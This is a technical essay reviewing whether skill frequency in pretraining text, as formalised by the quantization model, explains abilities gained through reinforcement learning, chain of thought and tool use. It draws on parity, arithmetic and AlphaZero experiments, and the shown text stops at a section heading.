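# Whether skill frequency in pretraining data explains capabilities gained through reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

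## What frequency models of skill learning claim and assume

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. During pretraining, the network learns grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming without being taught each one separately. The pretraining frequency of a skill, a fact or a type of solution is how often the pretraining text uses it. Some researchers hold that this frequency determines the order in which the network learns skills, with common skills coming early and rare ones late. A theory of this kind is called a frequency model.

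According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining, and leading developers then shifted to training pretrained models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Newer models also write out long reasoning before they answer, make several attempts at a problem, and run programs while working on it.

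According to frequency models, a language model learns skills in order of their frequency in text. In reinforcement learning, the training signal no longer comes from text, but pretraining frequency might still determine which skills the model learns, because training starts from the pretrained model. Learning might instead depend on how often skills appear in the model's own attempts. It could also depend on something other than frequency, such as the chance that an attempt succeeds or the stock of simpler skills that the model can combine into harder ones. Choosing among these explanations requires knowing the original theory's claims and assumptions.

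### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, set out the most explicit frequency model. They wanted to reconcile two observations. The first is that a network's loss, its average prediction error, falls smoothly as the network and its training data grow. The fall follows a power law, so each doubling of size or data shrinks the reducible part of the loss by the same factor. The second is that particular abilities often seem to appear abruptly as models get larger.

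Their account rests on three hypotheses. According to the first, the task of predicting text breaks up into discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and a network either has it or lacks it. The next hypothesis concerns order: some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network acquires the most useful ones first. A single number n, the count of skills learned so far, then describes the whole state of the network. Finally, Michaud and colleagues suppose that the frequencies with which text uses these skills follow Zipf's law, the pattern familiar from word counts, in which a few items are very common and a long tail of items is rare. If the skills stand in order from most to least used, the k-th skill has frequency

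f_k ∝ k^−(1+α),

where α is a positive constant that sets how quickly the tail thins out. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill is about 25 times rarer than the first and the hundredth about 630 times rarer.

The loss follows with a little algebra. Suppose every example draws on exactly one skill. Suppose also that the loss on such an example is b before the network has the skill and a afterwards, with the same a and b for all skills. A network with the first n skills then has average loss

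L_n = a + (b − a) · (f_(n+1) + f_(n+2) + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of examples that require a skill the network lacks. For a Zipf distribution, this share shrinks in proportion to n^−α, and so does the reducible loss, L_n − a. The simplifications do not affect this form much. For example, if rarer skills start from a higher loss, the formula gains a logarithmic factor that matters less as n grows.

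A developer can raise n by adding parameters or data. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, C, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C skills, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α. For data, suppose a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·f_k uses of the k-th skill, so the rarest skill the network learns is the one for which D·f_n = τ. This gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The exponent is smaller in magnitude than the one for parameters because each additional skill takes up the same network capacity but, being rarer, requires more data than the one before.

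Suppose a network must see a skill 1,000 times to learn it. If the skill appears once per million examples, the network needs a billion examples. A skill ten times rarer needs ten billion. After two billion examples, the network has seen the more common skill 2,000 times and the rarer one 200 times, so according to the theory it has learned the common skill and none of the rarer one.

The same example shows how a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt learning. On examples that require a given skill, the loss stays near b until the network learns the skill, then drops to a. But if only one example in a million requires the skill, that drop is divided by a million in the average loss. The network could go from total failure to total success on a test of that skill without visibly changing the overall loss, which combines many such drops at different times. For the value α ≈ 0.083 that Michaud and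 colleagues estimated for language models, tenfold more data would let a network learn about 8.4 times as many skills but lower the reducible loss by only 16 percent.

This calculation does not include difficulty. It gives every skill the same threshold τ, the same size C and the same drop in loss, so it predicts that a model will learn an obscure place name and a subtle step in a proof at the same time if text uses them equally often. In real text, though, harder skills are usually rarer too. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on what pretraining does, describes networks as learning basic correlations that occur all the time and then more complex ones that are rarer. When complexity and rarity rise together, the fact that a model learns rare skills late does not show which of the two delayed them.

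### How well the evidence supports it

Michaud and colleagues first checked that the mechanism can work, using an artificial dataset built to satisfy the hypotheses. A network receives 100 random bits and must report whether a particular set of three of them contains an odd or even number of ones. Each of 500 such sets forms a separate subtask, and extra input bits indicate which subtask applies. The subtasks appear with Zipf frequencies (α = 0.4). Small networks with a single hidden layer learned them roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then fell suddenly, while the average loss declined approximately as a power law.

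The experiment matched the theory's qualitative predictions better than its quantitative ones. The theory predicts that training time for a subtask is inversely proportional to the subtask's frequency. In the experiment, training time scaled as frequency to the power −0.81, so a subtask ten times rarer took about six and a half times as long. As a result, loss fell faster with training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

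Michaud and colleagues call their findings on real language models tentative. They studied Pythia, a family of openly available models, on about ten million tokens of text. For the six smaller models, the average loss followed a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083; the largest model, at 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit the line. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts, but on most it fell at several sizes. This could still fit the theory if most tokens draw on several skills at once, but the researchers concede that it may be simpler to assume the underlying learning is gradual. Telling the two explanations apart would take several training runs at each size, since chance differences between single runs can also produce a sharp drop.

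Michaud and colleagues then tried to measure skill frequencies directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently, they computed the gradient, the direction in which each token would push the network's parameters. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that such tokens rely on the same mechanism inside the network. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing cases of continuing a numbered sequence. If each group is a skill, group sizes should fall off with rank at a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more.

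This support is weak because the same procedure gave a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial dataset, where the true slope was −1.4. With an error that large, the method can do little to confirm an unknown slope. The tokens were also ones that a very small model already predicted well, so the sample leaves out the rare skills for which the theory's claims are most interesting.

Better support for the quantization model comes from training language models on a limited supply of text, which the model's inventors did not test. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four quantities of text, from 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. They tuned the number of passes over the text separately for each combination, then compared formulas for the final loss. The standard formula, the Chinchilla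 law, adds a term for model size to a term for data, so extra text should help small and large models equally. In the experiments, extra text helped the large models more. This is expected under the quantization model, because a small network has no room for the additional skills that more text would supply. A formula based on the quantization model, with four adjustable constants to Chinchilla's five, reduced the typical error of the fit from 0.027 to 0.013. A variant with one more constant, called SoftQ, reduced it to 0.008 and best predicted the results for the largest quantity of text.

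The data term in these formulas depends on the number of distinct tokens, not the number of passes over them. Repetition can help a network learn what the text supports, but it adds no new rare skills. If a text has only 100 distinct uses of a skill, ten passes present the skill 1,000 times, but the network still sees the same 100 cases and can memorise them without acquiring the skill. However, the fits concern average loss, and nobody in this study observed individual skills being learned. Xu and colleagues also note that a separate proposal by Merrill and colleagues leads to the same limiting behaviour, so a good fit does not show that the skills explanation is the right one.

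### A rival account of the timing

Frequency could determine which skill a model learns first without determining how much later it learns the others. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on two parity tasks, one of them ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times one would expect, and it began to improve quickly only once the network had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

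They trace it to the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Under plain gradient descent, a task that supplies a tenth of the gradient is learned at a tenth of the speed, so learning time rises in inverse proportion to frequency. Other optimizers rescale the gradient. In the extreme case, the optimizer uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and takes a step of fixed size. While the common task still produces errors, it determines nearly all the signs. Once those errors vanish, the rare task determines the signs and is learned at full speed. The rare task is therefore delayed by the time needed to learn the common one, regardless of how rare it is. Adam, the optimizer used in the parity experiment, behaves in a way that falls between plain gradient descent and this extreme.

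From these observations Liu and colleagues built a series of simplified models. In the simplest, the Domino model, skills are learned in strict sequence, each starting when the previous one is complete. The order is the same as in the quantization model, but rarity delays learning less. A skill ten times rarer might have to wait for only one more skill to be learned, whereas the quantization model requires ten times the data. The exponent of 0.81 in the earlier parity experiments, which also used Adam, likewise suggests that the delay grows less than proportionally with rarity. But a task with frequency 0.1 appears in practically every training batch. When a skill is so rare that most batches contain no example of it, the optimizer usually has no gradient for that skill to rescale, so it is doubtful that the delay stays this short for such rare skills.

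### What the derivation takes for granted

Four assumptions do most of the work in the quantization model, and ordinary pretraining makes all of them look natural.

The data distribution is fixed before training starts, so each f_k is a property of the text and does not change as the network learns. We can speak of a skill's frequency only because of this. Michaud and colleagues conclude from it that one could forecast a future ability by estimating how often the skill behind it would help to predict the training text.

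Every example also contains a correct target, the next token, whatever the network would have predicted. If the network gave that token a probability of one in a million, training still raises that probability, and the gradient is larger than if the prediction had been nearly right. Counting occurrences makes sense as a measure of learning because even a network with none of the skill learns something from each one.

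The model assumes that each example needs just one skill and that learning one skill makes another neither easier nor harder. Michaud and colleagues list this among the model's limitations and suggest that skills may form a hierarchy. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) relaxes the assumption. In this version, the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/f, where f is its frequency and κ is its difficulty given the skills the network already has. Frequency still affects the order of learning but no longer determines it alone. Computing the eighth power of a number, for example, is hard from scratch but fairly easy for a network that can square. When Minniti and colleagues trained networks on separate parity tasks of equal difficulty, the networks learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency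 and time of learning. When a composite task appeared 1.1 times as often as the simpler task it built on, the network learned the simpler one first. When it appeared five times as often, the network mostly learned the composite task first, without building on the simpler one.

The derivation never mentions the last assumption, that the network spends a fixed amount of computation on each answer. It treats a network as either having a skill or lacking it, with a loss of a or b accordingly. This leaves out a network that fails when it answers at once but succeeds when it has time to work the problem out.

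### Where reinforcement learning and longer computation depart from it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. It starts from a base model, which in the simplest case comes straight from pretraining. The model samples several complete attempts at each task, called rollouts, one token at a time. The program gives each rollout a reward, often 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token choices in better rollouts more probable and those in worse rollouts less probable. The updated model produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

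In reinforcement learning, the training distribution changes with every update because the model trains on its own rollouts. A solution method that appears in one rollout in a hundred may appear in half of them after it has earned some rewards. Its frequency in the training data is then both a cause and a result of learning. These frequencies can still follow regular patterns, and the experience of a system that plays against itself can have a Zipf distribution. But nobody can measure them in advance from a body of text.

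In reinforcement learning, a reward replaces the correct target. A failed rollout earns 0, which doesn't show the model what the right answer was. Let p0 be the initial success probability, meaning the chance that a single rollout solves a given task when reinforcement learning begins. If p0 is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of 16 rollouts succeeds is about 1.6 percent. In the other 98 percent of cases, every rollout scores 0 and the algorithm has no success to reinforce. The model can therefore learn almost nothing from a task that appears often in the training set, which is why some theories make learning time depend on p0, whereas older ones made it depend on frequency. A passing result also provides less information than the next word of a text, because a rollout can reach the right number through faulty steps and still earn the full reward.

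Success probability also changes what it means to have a skill. If a model makes k independent attempts at a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A task with p = 0.01 has a pass@1 of 1 percent, a pass@100 of 63 percent and a pass@1,000 of more than 99.9 percent. Whether the model "can" solve the task depends on how many attempts it is allowed, so the theory's sharp line between having and lacking a skill shifts with that number. Researchers use pass@k to look for abilities that a model shows only rarely. The measure overstates how well the model performs in practical use, because a person or a program must still pick out the attempt that worked.

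Repeated attempts are one form of inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. Another is chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before giving its answer. Each new token takes another pass through the network, so ten thousand tokens of reasoning take about ten thousand times as many passes as a one-token reply, and the amount of computation per answer is no longer fixed. The steps also don't contribute independently to success, because the benefit of improving one depends on how reliable the others are. If any error makes the answer wrong, a ten-step solution succeeds about 35 percent of the time when each step is 90 percent reliable, and about 90 percent of the time when each is 99 percent reliable. A problem can also be rare in the training data even when its steps are common. Hardly any text contains the product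 of two particular twelve-digit numbers, but single-digit multiplication and carrying appear often.

Tool use extends the computation beyond the network. The model writes a search query or a short program, other software runs it, and the model reads the result as text. A model with a calculator needs less arithmetic skill of its own, and one with a search engine can look up a fact that appeared too rarely in pretraining text for it to learn. In the terms of the quantization model, calling the tool is a common skill that replaces a rare one.

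Analysts disagree about how much of recent progress comes from inference-time compute rather than from reinforcement learning itself. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more training compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that extra inference compute is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve with it, but argues that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are limited and that reinforcement learning also enables some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute.

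## The view that pretraining frequency still governs through the base model

Reinforcement learning can reward a method on a task only if the model uses it in at least one rollout. When reinforcement learning begins, what the model writes closely follows its pretraining text, because a network minimises its prediction error by giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs in that text. If one in a hundred solutions to some type of problem sets up an equation and the rest are guesses, a well-trained base model will set up an equation in roughly one rollout in a hundred. A method's frequency in the pretraining text therefore determines how often it initially has a chance to earn a reward.

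On this view, reinforcement learning sharpens the base model, making solutions it could already sample more likely without adding new ones. If so, a method missing from the pretraining text should still be missing after reinforcement learning, and common methods should have an advantage over rare ones. Researchers can test these predictions only if they know what the pretraining text contained. Most developers do not publish it, so researchers cannot trace a gain back to the text by comparing pass@k in public models before and after reinforcement learning. The most informative experiments use models that researchers pretrained themselves on text of known composition.

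### Which pattern reinforcement learning amplifies

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures of open mathematical datasets. Nearly every mixture contained two collections of mathematical documents. The researchers added up to three sets of questions with worked solutions, each in a style they could recognise later. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with solutions written as short programs. OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million with solutions in a different code format, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million with solutions in ordinary prose. The mixtures differed in which sets they included and how many times the model passed over each. The researchers then trained the models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

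Before reinforcement learning, a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets answered in a mixture of their styles. Within one pass over the GSM8K questions, almost all of its answers were in the TinyGSM style, and it had made most of its gain in first-attempt accuracy. By the end of training, pass@64 had fallen slightly, which suggests that the model had lost some useful variety. When the researchers penalised the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, some prose answers survived and first-attempt accuracy was about the same. Models pretrained on every mixture they tried converged on a single style.

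Reinforcement learning did not always converge on the style most common in the base model's answers. In one run, the pretraining data contained TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1. The base model wrote 62 percent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 percent in the TinyGSM style, but reinforcement learning converged on TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the passes over OpenMathInstruct1 to eight. The base model's answers started out in similar proportions, and those in the TinyGSM style were again more accurate, but reinforcement learning converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy fell.

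In both runs, the winning style was the one with more examples in the pretraining text. Four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 come to 7.2 million examples, fewer than TinyGSM's 12.3 million, and eight passes come to 14.4 million, which is more. The comparison is rough, since solutions differ in length and a model probably learns less from a repeated example than from a new one. Still, it makes these two runs weaker evidence against the pretraining-frequency view than they appear from the shares of answers.

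Model size is a bigger problem for the view. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on the same three sets, reinforcement learning converged on prose, even though prose was initially the model's least common style and less accurate than its TinyGSM answers. The small and large models were trained on the same text, so its frequencies cannot explain why they ended up with different styles. The researchers suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose, while the smaller one relied on simpler code.

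Other results from the same experiments show that pretraining text matters even where it doesn't determine which kind of answer comes to dominate. Among models pretrained with one, two, four or eight passes over TinyGSM, the model with eight passes gained the most accuracy from reinforcement learning and had the highest accuracy afterwards. The researchers also tested the 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 4.8 to 9.6 percent for a model whose only question set in pretraining was TinyGSM. It rose from 33.4 to 43.6 percent for a model also pretrained on OpenMathInstruct2, which includes problems modelled on the MATH dataset. Both models were trained on the same questions in reinforcement learning, so the final 34-point difference between them came from pretraining.

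However, a style is a fairly weak proxy for a skill. All three sets teach a model to solve word problems, and a model that switches from prose to code could already use both. To see what happens to a rare ability, we need a task that the model can solve by one method but not the other.

### What a rare method costs

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) built such a task from parity. The model receives d random bits and must report whether the number of ones is odd or even. The pretraining data mixes short answers, which give only the result, with long answers, which reach it by giving the running parity after each bit. The share of long answers is p_cot (for "chain of thought").

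The model learns much more easily from the long answers than from the short ones. Researchers believe that a neural network needs a number of examples exponential in d to learn to compute the parity of d bits in a single step. Each step of a long answer only combines the previous result with one more bit, which a network learns quickly. After some pretraining, the model therefore writes a long, correct answer with probability p_cot, and otherwise writes a short answer that is correct half the time. Its overall accuracy is p_cot + (1 − p_cot)/2, or 62.5 percent when a quarter of the examples are long.

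That figure applies when the model samples its tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Under greedy decoding, where it always takes the most probable next token, Tsilivis and colleagues found a sharp threshold when the share of long answers (p_cot) was about one third. With 50 bits and p_cot at 25 percent, a transformer was still at chance after nearly 13 million training sequences. With a large enough share, such as 75 percent, it quickly reached perfect accuracy.

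The threshold follows from the model's first two choices. A long answer begins with the parity of the first bit alone, which is just the first bit. A short answer gives the parity of all the bits, which the model can't compute, so its first token matches the first bit half the time. Overall, the first token matches the first bit with probability (1 + p_cot)/2, which is always more than half, so a greedy model writes the first bit. Among answers that begin this way, long ones have weight p_cot and short ones have weight (1 − p_cot)/2. The model then continues only if p_cot is greater than (1 − p_cot)/2, or equivalently, greater than one third. Below that share, it stops after one token and is right half the time, even though it has fully learned the long method.

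Reinforcement learning removes the problem almost at once. In the simplest version, an algorithm called STaR, the model answers many questions, the algorithm discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on what is left. Suppose that 1 percent of answers are long. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 are long and all of them are correct, while 990 are short and about 495 of them are correct. The model now trains on 505 answers, 10 of them long. The ratio of long to short has gone from 1:99 to 2:99. As long as the short answers remain coin flips, the odds double again in every round:

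p_(n+1) = 2p_n / (1 + p_n).

Starting from 1 percent, the share of long answers becomes about 2, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4 and then 39.3 percent. It passes one third in the sixth round, after which even a greedy model solves the task. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the rarity, as this calculation shows:

| Initial share of long answers | Rounds to pass one third | Rollouts, on average, to see one long answer |
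|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 10 |
| 1% | 6 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 19 | 1,000,000 |

Tsilivis and colleagues proved a result of this form for a simplified model, a chain of linear predictors, with a reward that checks every step of an answer. Transformers behaved much the same way in their experiments. With p_cot at 25 percent, several reinforcement learning algorithms raised greedy accuracy from chance to 100 percent after relatively few samples, while the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. Answers grew longer because the filter keeps all the long answers and only half the short ones.

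Counting rounds understates the effect of rarity. The model can learn from long answers only if it produces some, and the last column of the table grows in direct proportion to their rarity. Suppose each round needs 100 long answers. If they start at 1 percent of rollouts, the first round takes about 10,000 rollouts, the second about 5,000, and all six together about 20,000. If they start at 0.1 percent, the total is about 200,000. A method that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many rollouts to bring out, which is the same inverse relation as in the quantization model.

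The base model must also have learned the rare method before reinforcement learning begins. When Tsilivis and colleagues started reinforcement learning too early in pretraining, answers grew longer but accuracy did not always improve. They found the same limit in multiplication, a harder task in which the long answers contained the steps of the grade-school procedure. For five-digit numbers, when a quarter of the examples had long answers, reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from about zero to nearly perfect. For seven-digit numbers, when a tenth of the examples had long answers, the models did not learn the procedure during pretraining in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning also failed.

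Tsilivis and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, a public model whose pretraining data they did not control. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, on GSM8K problems. Only 5 percent of the examples included the full solution, and the rest gave just the answer. Reinforcement learning quickly raised the model's accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned only on full solutions. Its accuracy then kept rising, and its answers stopped resembling the fine-tuning examples. The researchers think these later gains drew on the model's pretraining.

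### Starting share and success rate

The doubling in the parity task is a special case of a more general rule. Suppose a fraction s_i of rollouts uses method i, and the method succeeds with probability q_i. If the algorithm keeps only correct rollouts and the model then reproduces them exactly, the new share of method i is

s_i · q_i / (s_1·q_1 + s_2·q_2 + …).

If two methods start with shares s_1 and s_2 and have constant success rates q_1 and q_2, the ratio between their shares after n rounds is (s_1/s_2) · (q_1/q_2)^n. A method with a share of zero stays at zero, which is the core of the argument from pretraining. For any other method, the starting share gives an initial advantage or disadvantage, and the difference in success rates compounds every round. In five-digit multiplication, a blind guess is right about once in ten billion attempts, so one round of filtering would leave almost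 only long answers.

The rule explains how a less common style could overtake a more common one when Zhao and colleagues used four passes over OpenMathInstruct1. TinyGSM started with a 28 percent share, against 62 percent for OpenMathInstruct1, but its answers were more accurate. The rule fails for the run with eight passes, where TinyGSM was again more accurate and started with a similar share, but lost. This may be because success rates change during training. The additional pretraining on OpenMathInstruct1 may have made accuracy in that style improve faster once rewards began. In that case, pretraining frequency would affect the outcome in a way that a sample of the base model's answers doesn't reveal.

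### How much exposure is enough

Under the filtering rule, any share above zero eventually grows. A real training run has a limited number of rollouts, so there should be some level of exposure below which reinforcement learning fails in practice. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, looked for this threshold with synthetic arithmetic problems. Each problem starts as a graph in which some quantities are calculated from others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the number of operations measures the problem's depth. A template then turns the graph into a story, such as one about animals in zoos or schools in different cities, so the same calculation can appear in different settings. The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of these problems. An attempt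 counted as correct only if every intermediate step and the final answer were right.

To test transfer to a rare setting, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems, which always had two operations, made up 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 percent of the pretraining text. The models then went through reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems covering all numbers of operations, half of them about schools. Models pretrained with 0 or 0.1 percent school problems failed to transfer their skill to that setting. Those with 1 percent or more succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, and their pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

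Half of the reinforcement learning problems were about schools, but the reward stayed flat for the models with the least exposure to that setting in pretraining. An exposure of 0.1 percent still comes to about 10 million tokens, which must have included thousands of school problems. Exposure to a setting is evidently not enough if the model's success probability there is still too low for rollouts to earn rewards.

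The 1 percent threshold is approximate and depends on the training setup. The researchers tried only a few levels, so for these models it lies somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percent. It also depends on what the rare examples contain. In a separate test, school problems again made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining text but ranged from 2 to 20 operations, and the models transferred well even when reinforcement learning included no school problems. The share of school problems in the reinforcement learning data matters too. When two-operation school problems made up 1 percent of the pretraining data, there was little transfer with 0 or 1 percent school problems in reinforcement learning, but with 10 percent, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points.

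### The edge of competence

Zhang and colleagues also varied the depth of the problems. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the model could then solve nearly all problems of that depth, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They ran reinforcement learning on this base model four times, each time on problems of a different depth.

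On problems no deeper than those in pretraining, every run improved first-attempt accuracy and none improved pass@128, as the sharpening view predicts. On deeper problems, the result depended on the training data. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 at that depth and also at 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. The reward stagnated when the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, because the model almost never solved one, and when they were within the pretraining range, because the model had little left to learn. The researchers call the useful range between these the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails on a single attempt but sometimes succeeds when it has many.

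This result goes against the stricter of the two predictions. Problems with 15 operations did not occur in pretraining, and the base model almost never solved them in 128 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it often could. This is expansion, meaning that a model comes to solve problems that the base model did not solve within a large, stated number of attempts. Supporters of the frequency view can reply that the deeper problems were new only in their length, since the model had been trained on each kind of operation many times. But then the relevant frequency is that of the individual steps. The frequency of whole problems no longer explains much, because the model could learn from problems with 12 operations but not from those with 18, although both were equally absent from the pretraining text.

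Frequency is a better guide to the final level of performance. In further runs, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of the deepest pretraining problems, those with 8 to 10 operations, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. Models that saw more of these problems performed better both before and after reinforcement learning. But the gain from reinforcement learning was largest when these problems made up about 20 percent of the text, where pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by more than 22 points, and smaller when they made up half. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model with the most passes over TinyGSM gained the most. The two findings may be compatible if even eight passes left those models well short of mastery.

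Developers can also add exposure late, through mid-training, which is next-token training on selected data between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared ways to split a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations in both stages. First-attempt accuracy at that depth was highest with mostly mid-training and a little reinforcement learning, while on problems with 15 to 20 operations it was highest with a little mid-training and a lot of reinforcement learning. With larger compute budgets, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on these deepest problems, so the extra exposure helped but wasn't necessary.

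### Reasoning data in a larger model

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and most of them were trained on little besides mathematics. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested the effect of pretraining data at a more realistic scale, using models with 8 billion parameters pretrained on a trillion tokens each. One model was pretrained only on a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the others, a fifth of the text was questions with reasoned answers, mostly in mathematics, science and programming. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to two of the models, the one pretrained without reasoning data and the one pretrained with the broadest mixture of it.

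After all three stages, the model with reasoning data in its pretraining averaged 56.7 percent on eight benchmarks, and the model without it averaged 37.9 percent. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, they scored 45.2 and 12.3 percent. When Akter and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning data for the model without early reasoning data, its average rose from 26.6 to 34.0 percent, still below the 37.3 percent of the weakest model pretrained on such data.

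These numbers support the claim that the results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the base model. They are weaker evidence about timing, because the better model was trained on reasoning text earlier and also on more of it in total. Doubling a fine-tuning set does not make up for 200 billion tokens. Akter and colleagues also argue that the early advantage grows at each stage, but they used different benchmarks after pretraining and after reinforcement learning, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

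In another of their comparisons, two models devoted the same fifth of pretraining to reasoning data from different sources. One used a diverse collection of 336 billion tokens. The other used 1.2 million carefully chosen examples, which must have been repeated many times to fill that share. Measured straight after pretraining, the diverse data improved the average score by 11.4 points and the small set by 2.3. Reasoning text was equally frequent in both cases, so the difference came from what the text contained. This fits the finding from data-limited pretraining that distinct examples of a skill help more than repetitions of the same ones.

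### Why a threshold does not give an ordering

The quantization model's claim about the order and timing of skills is stronger than any of these experiments can support. The reinforcement learning experiments mostly support a minimum level of exposure, below which the model cannot make use of rewards and above which it can. If two skills are both above that minimum, we still can't predict which the model will acquire first. A direct test would give a single model many equally difficult skills at different frequencies and record the order in which reinforcement learning brought them out. Zhang and colleagues instead compared separate models that differed in their exposure to one setting.

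Under the filtering rule, a rarer method can take over before a more common one. Suppose a useful method accounts for 1 percent of rollouts on one task and succeeds four times as often as the method it competes with. Its odds quadruple each round, so it makes up more than half of the rollouts after four rounds. On another task, the useful method starts at 10 percent but succeeds only one and a half times as often as its rival, so it needs six rounds to pass half, despite starting out ten times more common. Pretraining frequency would predict the order reliably only if the two methods had the same advantage over their rivals.

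The best reply is that success rates also come from pretraining. A model trained on more examples of a method should carry it out more accurately, as the models trained with repeated passes over TinyGSM did, so frequency could determine both the method's starting share and how fast that share grows. But if frequency were the only factor, two models pretrained on the same text should converge on the same method, and the 150-million and 1-billion-parameter models of Zhao and colleagues converged on different ones.

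## The view that frequency governs again within reinforcement learning's own experience

Reinforcement learning generates its own data, so a frequency law might still hold if the counts came from that data instead of the pretraining text. On this view, a model first masters the situations it meets most often during reinforcement learning, and pretraining frequency matters only because it shapes the first rollouts. Two models pretrained on the same text could then settle on different methods, as Zhao and colleagues' small and large models did, because their experience could diverge once reinforcement learning began.

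Board-game programs that learn only from their own games are a better first test of this idea than language models, whose experience always starts with pretraining text.

### Board games without any text

AlphaZero learns a board game by playing against itself. Its neural network receives a position and estimates who will win and which moves look promising. A tree search uses these estimates to explore continuations and pick a move. After each game, training adjusts the network's estimate of who will win from each position towards the actual result.

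*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) counted how often each position came up in the training games of agents with networks of different sizes. In Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game on a board with rotating quarters, the counts followed Zipf's law, with frequency falling roughly as rank to the power −0.8 to −1.0. The exponent hardly varied between agents playing the same game and was close to the one other researchers had found in human games of Go.

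The pattern comes mostly from how the game branches. In an idealised game, every turn offers seven moves, players choose at random, and no two sequences lead to the same position. After one move there are 7 positions, each occurring in a seventh of games. After two moves there are 49, each occurring in one game out of 49. Each further turn multiplies the number of positions by seven and divides the frequency of each by seven, so frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank, in steps that correspond to turns. When Neumann and Gros simulated random play under the real rules, the steps blurred into something close to a power law, and learned play smoothed the curve further.

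They then measured how accurately trained Connect Four agents judged each position, using a solver to find the correct result under perfect play. Errors were smallest on the most frequent positions and grew as positions became rarer, and larger networks made smaller errors. The frequent positions come early in the game, when the most continuations remain, and the solver took longest on them. In ordinary text, rare things are usually also difficult, but in Connect Four the agents were more accurate on the frequent positions even though these were harder to solve.

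This is good evidence for frequency, but a position that is "hard" for a solver may not be hard for a network. A solver has to search an enormous tree to evaluate the opening position, while a network that has seen it in every game can memorise one number for it. The result may therefore reflect memorising positions more than acquiring skills. It also comes from comparing finished agents of different sizes, so it shows which positions they evaluated most accurately, not when each agent learned them.

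### Where the quantization model does not fit

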